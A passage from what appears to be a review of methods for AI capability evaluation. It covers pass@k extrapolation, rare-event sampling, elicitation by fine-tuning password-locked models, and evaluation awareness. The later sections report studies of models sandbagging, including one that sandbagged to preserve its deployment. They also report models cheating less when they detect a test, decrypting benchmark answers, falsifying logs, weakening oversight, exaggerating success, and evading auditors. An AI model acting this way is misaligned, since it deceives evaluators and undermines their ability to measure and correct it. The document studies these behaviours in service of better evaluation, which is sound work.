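Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why the common shortcut of fitting a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k works badly. The estimates for different k come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line can also predict success rates above 100%. They instead assume that the success probabilities of the tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After fitting both to the observed successes, they calculate

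pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large k, the share of unsolved tasks falls roughly as k^(−α), and α describes how many tasks have a success probability close to zero. Since the hardest tasks determine the result, the method also gives them more of the attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues compared the predictions with data from 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks, which covered programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their method came closest to the true values across models and datasets. An earlier method, which also fitted a beta distribution but first sorted the success rates into bins, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

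The accuracy still depends on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task generally do not determine pass@k for any k above n, even with infinitely many tasks. In the simplest case, a model gets one attempt per task and solves 10% of the tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, pass@100 is almost 100%. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@100 is 10%. One attempt per task cannot distinguish these possibilities, even with a million tasks. In general, if p is the model's chance of solving a given task in one attempt, n attempts per task reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ over the tasks, while pass@k also depends on higher powers.

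They measured the resulting uncertainty on the same kind of 10,000-attempt data. The table shows the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of values consistent with the results of only 16 or 64 attempts per task. The ranges leave out ordinary sampling error, so the uncertainty in a real test would be larger.

| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
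|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Going from 16 to 64 attempts removes nearly all of this uncertainty, although 64 is still far below 1,000. But the beta method can still be wrong at 64 attempts. On GSM8K, it predicted that 0.001% of tasks would remain unsolved, when the actual share was about 200 times higher. All the remaining failures came from a single problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. A smooth curve can't represent one isolated hard problem.

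Singh and Singh also give a bound that holds for any distribution of difficulty. Let a and b be the lower and upper confidence limits for the share of tasks unsolved after n attempts. Then

a^(k/n) ≤ 1 − pass@k ≤ b

If 30 of 100 tasks remain unsolved after 16 attempts, the 95% confidence limits on the unsolved share are 21% and 40%. Pass@32 is therefore between 60% and 95.5%. After 1,000 attempts, the upper limit is indistinguishable from 100%. The guarantee is useful if the attacker will make twice as many attempts as the evaluator, but not if the attacker will make sixty times as many.

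### Estimating very small success rates

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million random samples. Estimating an equally rare rate of success at something dangerous takes just as many. Several 2026 methods need fewer samples because they sample the rare event more often than it naturally occurs and then correct for this.

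The standard correction is importance sampling. The evaluator draws answers from an altered distribution q, in which the event is common, and gives each one the weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y under the original model:

estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ [p(y_i)/q(y_i)], summed over the answers that show the event

If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10 million under the original model and 1 in 100 under the altered one, each appearance counts as 0.00001 of an event.

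Kim and colleagues altered the distribution of questions. They tested three small models on school mathematics problems in which names and numbers vary, and found that failures clustered at particular values. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By concentrating on such values, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. But their method relies on failures already observed, and they left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures.

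In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) held the prompt fixed and trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that kept the copy close to the original. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. Precision was still modest. For the rarest events on GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth 95% of the time. The other model they tested, Gemma-2, has only 2.6 billion parameters, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a leading model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that its method was 10 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for harmful answers with probabilities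 around 10⁻⁴.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a second model. It uses the model's internal activity to estimate which partly written answers are more likely to end in the rare event, and allocates more samples to those.

Any of these methods can greatly underestimate an event's probability if the altered sampling never reaches one of the ways the event can happen. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that methods which search over inputs often return exactly zero for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, because they find no input that triggers the event. Another method, which recombines internal activations, never returns zero but tends to overestimate. The choice between them depends on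 how much harm each kind of error does, and for a safety test an overestimate usually does less.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind describes only a stated distribution of prompts or answers. It measures how often a random attempt would succeed, which bounds the success of an attacker who tries at random, but one who searches intelligently can do much better.

### Searching instead of sampling

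A prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly tests prompts and uses the results to write new ones. MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. GEPA uses a language model to revise the prompt based on records of earlier attempts.

Whether a search guided by earlier scores beats random sampling depends on how well the scores of tested prompts predict those of untested ones. The prompt with 20 two-way choices has 1,048,576 possible formats. If the effects of the choices add up and the tests are precise, an evaluator can find the best format in 21 tests by changing one choice at a time and keeping every change that helps. Random sampling would need about 3.1 million draws for a 95% chance of finding it. But if one format works and all the others fail equally, the scores of the failed formats don't show which changes lead toward the one that works, and the search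 does no better than chance.

Sclar and colleagues' experiment with small formatting edits suggests that, in older models, the scores of formats already tried did little to guide a search for better ones. Searching over the content of the instructions looks more promising, because a failed attempt often shows what the instructions lacked. For example, if the model submitted its program without running it, the tester can add an instruction to run the program first.

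A model's average score can also rise while it does worse on some questions. Faghih and colleagues' October study, which included 20 runs of GEPA and MIPROv2, found that prompt optimisation, like larger models and extended reasoning, makes some questions easier to get right and others harder. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve should therefore keep the earlier prompts, since the attacker can use whichever works.

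Wilks's rule does not apply to the prompts an optimiser produces, because they are not random draws. Even five hundred failed prompts may all be variations on one bad idea. An evaluator who wants both a high lower bound on the best score and a limit on the share of better configurations has to reserve part of the budget for random sampling.

Forecasts can help an evaluator decide how to spend the rest of a testing budget. Jones and colleagues considered an evaluator who can generate many attack prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Forecasts from the first few hundred prompts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' highest elicitation probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

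### Fine-tuning on a few examples

An evaluator can fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on examples of the task, instead of looking for the right prompt. This can bring out an ability that no known prompt reaches. To find out how well fine-tuning works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, the capable model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one 1 billion. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

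On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution contains far too little information to teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

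Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on programming helped with mathematics when the researchers had locked both, even under different passwords. This could help an evaluator who has no demonstrations of a dangerous skill or does not want to create any. But training on an area that the researchers had never locked was much less effective, so an evaluator cannot count on harmless examples to reveal a dangerous ability.

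The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own performance with the password, and extra demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The same problem arises with any model that is better at a task than the people who write its demonstrations.

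An evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the ability to write programs and to criticise them. It failed on mathematics when the model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved the problems, because there was hardly any correct work to reward. If each of the 32,000 solutions from 50 rounds had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the chance of seeing even one correct solution would be about 3%.

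Password-locked abilities are probably easier to recover than other hidden abilities, because the researchers had trained the capable model specifically on the task. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that acquired it afterwards.

More recent work tries to make the test harder. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on an easily unlocked model shows mainly that the lock was weak, and adds training stages that make its models resist both prompting and fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a second version whose internal activity, as well as its answers, changes when the password is absent. The evaluator can partly restore the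 ability by writing the first words of the model's reply. The method compares the model's activity with and without those words to find the components to adjust. It never uses the password, which a real evaluator would not have.

Such tests also need proof that the ability still exists, since training a model to fail may have destroyed it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) therefore requires its locked models to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. It also includes ordinary models, so that testers who report hidden abilities in every model lose points.

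*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels can match or exceed training with them. It also cites evidence that models without further training match or exceed the pass@k of their trained versions when k is large enough. In those cases, training mainly enabled the model to produce in one attempt what it could already produce given many attempts.

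### When fine-tuning does not raise the score

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge answers with the help of AI, describes an attempt to improve GPT-4o's judgment of answers by fine-tuning it on 72 records of research by the two best human participants. The trained model did no better than the original did when asked directly. GPT-4o may have lacked the ability, 72 records may have been too few, or the records may have been hard for it to imitate.

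How much such a failure shows depends on how likely the training was to succeed if the ability was there. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has a hidden ability. If the training would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure reduces the suspicion to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If the training would reveal it only 30% of the time, the suspicion falls just to 15%.

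To estimate that success rate, an evaluator can take a copy of the model, lock a skill it is known to have behind a password, and run the same training on the copy. If the training fails to open the lock, its failure on the original model means little. If it opens the lock, any ability hidden in the original must be harder to release than the locked one. Password locks open easily, so the measured success rate is probably too high, which would make a failure on the original less reassuring than it appears. This control cannot rule out an undetectable trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, or a model that resists the training on purpose.

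If fine-tuning on written examples fails to elicit a skill, the model might also still show it with better tools, a different scaffold or a larger token budget, and more extensive training might teach the skill from scratch. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their locked models to represent only abilities that some prompt could elicit, so unlocking those models is no evidence about these other gains.

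As with hints, fine-tuning that raises the score may have revealed an ability or taught one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate the two. For a safety test, the distinction matters most when the public can use the model only through a company's service and nobody outside the company can change the weights.

### A margin for later improvements

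Even a thorough search can use only the techniques known at the time of the test. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues argued that AI systems can become significantly more capable without expensive retraining. An evaluator who wants a result to stay valid for some months therefore has to leave a margin between the measured score and the level that would require stronger safeguards.

A margin in percentage points works poorly near the top of a test, where a much more capable model may gain only a few points. The length of tasks a model can handle is a better scale, because it has no maximum. Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards when a model can complete 40-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time, and its tests show a limit of 10 hours. If better scaffolds and cheaper tokens double that limit every six months, the margin will last a year. If the test itself understated the model by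 a factor of two, it will last only six months. In general,

time left = doubling time × log₂(danger level / (measured level × understatement))

The doubling time and the understatement are uncertain, but past results give some idea of their size. In AISI's hacking tests, for instance, an evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have needed a sevenfold margin just to cover what the best models could do with 50 million.

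Such results cover only improvements somebody has already found, so a margin based on them is a forecast and could be wrong. A company that controls access to its model can correct a wrong forecast by retesting every few months with the newest scaffolds and restricting the model if the margin is gone. A company that publishes the weights can't take them back, so its margin has to cover everything anyone later does with the model.

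## What if the model changes when it is tested?

Retesting a model every few months keeps its results current only if it does as well on the tests as it would elsewhere. The main objection to comparing AI evaluation with radar is that a model may not:

1. Sampling many angles gives a reliable picture of a radar target because the target is indifferent to the beam.
2. A model may recognise a test and act differently because of it.
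3. Every configuration that an evaluator tries is part of a test.
4. All the evaluator's measurements may therefore contain the same error, which further measurements will repeat.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that evaluators are testing it. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) makes clear that the term does not imply consciousness. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the model or its developer intends it. A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, and most of the evidence is about recognition.

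### An error that more tests repeat

Let μ be a model's typical score in real use. The result of test i is

X_i = μ + b + e_i

where b is a bias that all the tests share and e_i is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the random errors of n tests are independent, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

More tests shrink σ²/n but leave b² unchanged.

Suppose a model would solve 60% of a set of tasks in real use but solves 45% in tests, so b is −15 points. Suppose also that σ is 10 points. The evaluator doesn't know about the bias and reports the usual 95% interval, ±1.96σ/√n.

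| Tests | Typical error (root mean square) | Reported interval | Chance that it contains 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 points | ±19.6 points | 68% |
| 4 | 15.8 | ±9.8 | 15% |
| 25 | 15.1 | ±3.9 | almost zero |

The extra tests barely improve the estimate, but they make the evaluator far more confident in it.

A model can produce the same bias even if it recognises only some of the tasks as tests. If it recognises 30% of the tasks as tests, and solves 60% of the tasks it doesn't recognise but 10% of those it does, its expected score is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

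If the model recognises only some of the tests, the search for its best score is affected less, because one success is enough. If it had an independent 90% chance of recognising each of 50 configurations, the probability that it would fail to recognise at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But tests often share a revealing clue, such as an invented company or an empty file system, and then the model may recognise all 50.

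Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. Decrypting the answers takes skill, but counting these cases as successes overstates how well the model searches.

### A fixed function of its input

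Testing does not change a model once its developer has frozen the weights. For an input x and weights w, the model gives each possible reply y a fixed probability p(y | x, w), whether x comes from an evaluator or a customer. The model can recognise a test only from what x contains, so recognition is one more way in which the score depends on the configuration.

Seen this way, the bias is a difference between two averages. Let T be the distribution of configurations that evaluators use, and U the distribution found in real use. Then

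b = E_T[S(c)] − E_U[S(c)]

A radar engineer would have the same problem on a test range that showed aircraft only from the front. Even a thousand frontal measurements would give the wrong estimate of the echo from the side, although the aircraft never changed.

This answers the claim that testing itself alters the model, but it does not give evaluators access to U. An engineer can usually turn the aircraft to measure its echo from another angle, but real use of a model involves private files, long correspondence and tools that control real equipment, much of which evaluators cannot obtain. They can replay a recorded conversation, but that reproduces the real input only up to the model's next reply. If that reply differs from the recorded one, the evaluator has to invent what happens next, and the invented material may reveal that the model is being tested.

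Training can also make a model perform poorly when its input shows signs of a test, either because the developer wants this or because the training happens to reward it. Randomly sampling test configurations then gives no protection, since every sample carries those signs. An ordinary aircraft's shape determines the angles at which its echo nearly vanishes, regardless of where an engineer chooses to measure. Designers of stealth aircraft, however, direct the weakest echoes toward the radars they expect. An engineer who suspects this can measure from the side, but an evaluator may not know which feature of the input the model responds to.

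T and U can give different scores even when the model doesn't recognize the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that mistakes a test for real use but still behaves differently after release, because the test was a poor imitation of the job. For example, a model that designs a company's security system in a test may later get a different role in cybersecurity. Evaluators therefore still have to choose the right tasks, even if they have removed every sign of a test.

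### When the target really does change

Radar targets can change too. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Science of Stealth*, an F-22 fighter with its weapons bay open reflects more radar than its underside does with the doors closed, and much more than the aircraft does nose-on. An engineer who measured the aircraft only with the doors closed would underestimate its echo when it releases a weapon.

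Air forces also change their aircraft because others are watching. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-35s Have Flown Patrols Over Eastern Europe Without Radar Reflectors* (2022) explains that F-35 stealth fighters deployed abroad usually carry four reflectors, which enlarge their radar echo so that foreign radars cannot record the true one. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, photographs showed F-35s over Poland without the reflectors.

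An opponent who recorded a thousand peacetime flights from every angle would have measured only an F-35 with reflectors. In the notation above, b would be large and positive, and more flights would not reduce it. The opponent would then greatly overestimate the distance at which it could detect the aircraft in wartime. A sandbagging model produces an error of the opposite sign, because its score is too low, but both errors lead the observer to underestimate a threat. The opponent has one advantage over someone testing a model, because the reflectors are visible in photographs.

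The air force changes the target when it bolts the reflectors on, so the fixed-function reply does not cover this case. A developer could do the same by giving evaluators a different version of a model from the one it releases. Other changes are more ordinary, and some affect only the input.

| Change | Weights | Input | Effect on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Change | Same | They describe a different model |
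| Silent update by the provider | May change | Hidden instructions or filters may change | They may no longer apply, although the model's name is the same |
| Stored memory | Same | Notes from earlier sessions are added | They depend on what the model did before |
| Learning within a conversation | Same | Earlier turns stay in the text | Scores on early turns may not hold for later ones |

If the weights stay the same, an evaluator can treat the change as another part of the test configuration. For example, a test can include a month of stored notes or begin at the fiftieth turn of a conversation. But memory makes repeated runs dependent on each other. If a model saves its solutions during the first run and scores higher on the second, the gain may come from its notes, so the evaluator has to clear the memory between runs or report the order of the runs.

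A change to the model's weights is more serious because the evaluator may not notice it. Suppose a provider's update lowers a model's true score from 60% to 55%. If the evaluator runs 200 fresh tasks before the update and 200 after, the difference has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the evaluator would probably attribute the drop to chance. Using the same tasks both times makes the comparison more precise, but evaluators don't have to guess whether the model changed if the provider tells them about each update.

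### Evidence that behaviour depends on the test

Most research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, concerns how the model behaves, for example whether it cheats or obeys a harmful request. A model that recognizes a test may give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often recognize tests, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a report in The Decoder. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months.

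*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises figures Anthropic has published for its own models. The figures come from automated audits of the models' behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the internal activity links awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

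These percentages don't measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of audits and awareness affected a choice in 43%. The rate without awareness would still be 1% if none of those choices affected whether the model misbehaved, but it could be as high as 44% if the model would otherwise have misbehaved in all of that 43%.

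*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated on a honeypot, a test built to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, chosen because adding the line had been most revealing there for earlier models, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had a flawed grader but was not designed as a trap. Its low cheating rate on honeypots, about 10% on average, may therefore not predict well how it behaves elsewhere.

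Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares OpenAI's tests with real use on long tasks in which a model comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to respond safely. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

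Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that the task was an evaluation, which made no significant difference to the success rate. Naming the correct objective or a false one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain why a single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, because the line identified the task as a benchmark and also described what the benchmark measured.

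*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B's written reasoning about requests from a safety dataset. When the model reasoned that a request was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the request was testing its boundaries. Abdelnabi and Salem also report that awareness can make models comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed number of points, because even the sign of b depends on what the model thinks is being tested.

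Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure how much testing changes its behavior. In *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, which covers about 32,000 runs of six models, the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' written remarks did. One reason is that the number of remarks can also depend on a model's refusals. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributes mainly to more refusals and different wording in them. A model can also recognize a test without changing its behavior much. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that the company had seen "only modest behavioral effects".

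### Evidence of hidden capability

When a model recognises a test, its capability score is wrong only if it fails tasks it could solve. There is much less evidence of this than of models that stop cheating when they recognise a test, which does not hide any ability.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, when asked to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* cites 2024 work by van der Weij and colleagues in which models adjusted their performance to resemble that of less capable systems. That work leaves open whether any model sandbags without instructions.

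Apollo Research (2025), which tests models for deception, designed an experiment to find out whether a model changes its behavior when it is tested. The model gets ten multiple-choice questions in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. While working on them, it finds a document in which its developers say they hope for a low score, because a high one would require them to remove some of its knowledge. In one variant, the model is not told to pursue a goal, so a deliberate wrong answer is its own response to the document.

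Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, ran this kind of test on OpenAI's o3. The model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in its main capability training, and in 10.8% in the released version, after safety training. Over the same period, the share of samples in which it reasoned about grading or oversight from outside the scenario rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

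Another version of the capability training reversed the incentive, so that a low score would block the model's release. In the original version, the model reasoned about the test more as training went on, but in the reversed version it did not. The increase was therefore a response to the consequences described in the text, not a general habit of commenting on tests.

The 10.8% does not estimate how often o3 sandbags on ordinary capability tests, because those tests rarely contain a document that rewards failure. During capability training, the share of samples in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. That zero is only partly reassuring, because the measure excludes broader reasoning about grading, which increased on capability tests too.

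According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark sandbagged to preserve its deployment, and that it mentioned tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. The sandbagging is good evidence that a current model will underperform when the scenario gives it a reason to. A model that inferred the same reason on its own during an ordinary test would be much harder to catch.

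### Can auditors detect sandbagging?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, led by AISI, tested this. A red team prepared five models from Llama-3.3-70B. It password-locked two to underperform on some tests and left the other three honest. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models. To mislead them, the red team had given some models odd habits, such as using double negatives.

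In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations written by a stronger model, and it classified two of the five correctly.

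Two weeks' work by a small team was not enough to detect sandbagging reliably. The auditors did not necessarily do worse than guessing, since a team that tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. They did better in an easier practice game but still missed one sandbagger.

Sandbagging models trained to copy the answers of a real, weaker model were harder to detect than those trained to follow an instruction to underperform. This makes sense because a model that deliberately picks wrong answers may fail easy questions and solve hard ones, while a model that imitates a weaker one well fails the same questions the weaker model would.

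Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on one correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. But it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on demonstrations from tests where the model was not sandbagging did not work, and neither did training against refusals.

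False alarms would matter even more outside the game, where sandbaggers may be rare. Suppose one model in a hundred sandbags, and a method catches 90% of sandbaggers but also flags 20% of honest models. Among flagged models, the share that sandbag is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 4.3%

If a model scores higher after training, an evaluator who only wants to know what it can do may not need to know whether it had been sandbagging or had misunderstood the task, because the higher score counts either way. The reason for the earlier low score matters when deciding whether to trust the model or its developer.

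The game could be harder or easier than the real problem. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to write down a plan that auditors could read. A model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in writing, but it might also resist training.

### More realistic tests

If models recognize tests from clues in the input, evaluators can try to remove those clues. AIAIAI.FYI recommends realistic data and tool responses in test environments, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario around it. Removing instructions to reflect on their situation also eliminated the models' awareness of being tested, even in capable models. These were open-weight models, and most of them hardly ever mentioned tests to begin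 with.

The fixed-function reply gives a way to calculate how realistic a test has to be. Suppose a program receives complete records of the model's inputs, half from tests and half from real use, and has to tell them apart. If the best possible program is right with probability A, then

|b| ≤ 2A − 1

A success rate always lies between 0 and 1, so two distributions of inputs that overlap almost completely must give almost the same average success rate. If no program could tell the two distributions apart with more than 55% accuracy, the bias would be at most 10 percentage points.

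In practice, the evaluator knows only how well a particular program separated the records. A program's failure to separate them is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the bias is small, because the model may respond to a clue that the program missed. If a program is right 90% of the time, the bound on the bias is at least 80 points, which is too high to provide that guarantee. The actual bias may still be small, as the modest effects in Sonnet 5 suggest.

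Realistic tests also become more expensive as the stakes rise. A short conversation is easy to imitate convincingly, but a model that appears to control a bank's payments for six months could reason that no tester would pay for such an elaborate fake. A model that misbehaves only in situations too expensive to stage would pass every test that testers could afford to run.

### Real use, internal states and training

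Evaluators can avoid having to imitate real use by studying it directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used language models to judge about 8,600 real programming sessions. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of weakening oversight without permission, and 1.8% a severe case of exaggerating success. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. Real use evidently varies too, and a developer who checked only its own staff's sessions could have missed the problem.

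Comparing a model's capability in tests and in real use is useful when the tasks are matched. If a model repairs 70% of faulty programs for customers and 40% of equally hard ones in tests, either it is sandbagging or the tests are flawed. But this evidence is available only after release, and customers rarely ask for the dangerous skills that matter most. Models also occasionally suspect a test during real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal programming conversations and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

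Stealth shaping works mainly against high-frequency radars, and The Aviationist notes that radars below 300 MHz can detect such aircraft more easily. Reading a model's internal activity is a similar attempt to measure something that the disguise may not cover. Researchers look for a direction in that activity, a unit vector v, that separates tests from ordinary conversations. They can then suppress it while the model runs, for example by replacing the activity h at some layer with

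h′ = h − (h·v)v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. If the model's behaviour changes and removing a random direction has much less effect, awareness was probably influencing the behaviour.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic on an experiment of this kind. Suppressing one direction linked to test awareness in a Claude model, apparently Opus 4.6, moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random directions and the other directions Anthropic had linked to awareness had substantially smaller effects. The original test had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. Ivanov thinks Anthropic still greatly underestimates awareness that models do not express. A model may represent a test in several ways, and suppressing one leaves the others in place. In the auditing game, detectors built from internal activity gave useful signals but also reacted to the double negatives.

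Developers can also train a model further to do the task well, which is the most promising remedy for sandbagging if the evaluator has good demonstrations. Training it not to mention tests is risky, because the model may keep reasoning about them without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* suggests acting earlier, by limiting the amount of material about evaluations in the training data.

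In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 has an incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and release, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the test.

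## What should an evaluation run and report?

METR's guidelines for capability elicitation (METR, 2024) give a procedure and a rule for when to stop, but no set number of configurations to run. The evaluator trains the model in basic tool use and instruction-following, gives it the best scaffold available, and then improves the setup on a set of development tasks. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator either runs them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, or runs a few and explains why those should do best. The final score comes from separate test tasks.

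How much the evaluator has to fix depends on why the model fails:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it when it has plenty of tokens left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may avoid mistakes on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones.

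The evaluator must deal with every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test. The evaluator can stop working on the other failures after addressing all the major causes, or the top five if new kinds keep appearing.

When a spurious failure appears in the final test, METR lets the evaluator either repair the fault and run the task again or count the run as a success. Suppose a model solves 30 of 80 tasks, and 10 of its failures are spurious. Counting those 10 as successes gives a score of 50%, but if the model solves only 6 of them after the repair, the score is 45%. METR acknowledges in its *autonomy evals guide* that the method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss failures that were easy to fix. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but it had not yet run a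 full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

METR's own best-known measurements involved less elicitation than this for most models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports in an appendix that METR researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models used the same scaffold with at most minor changes. The paper calls the results a "reasonable lower bound".

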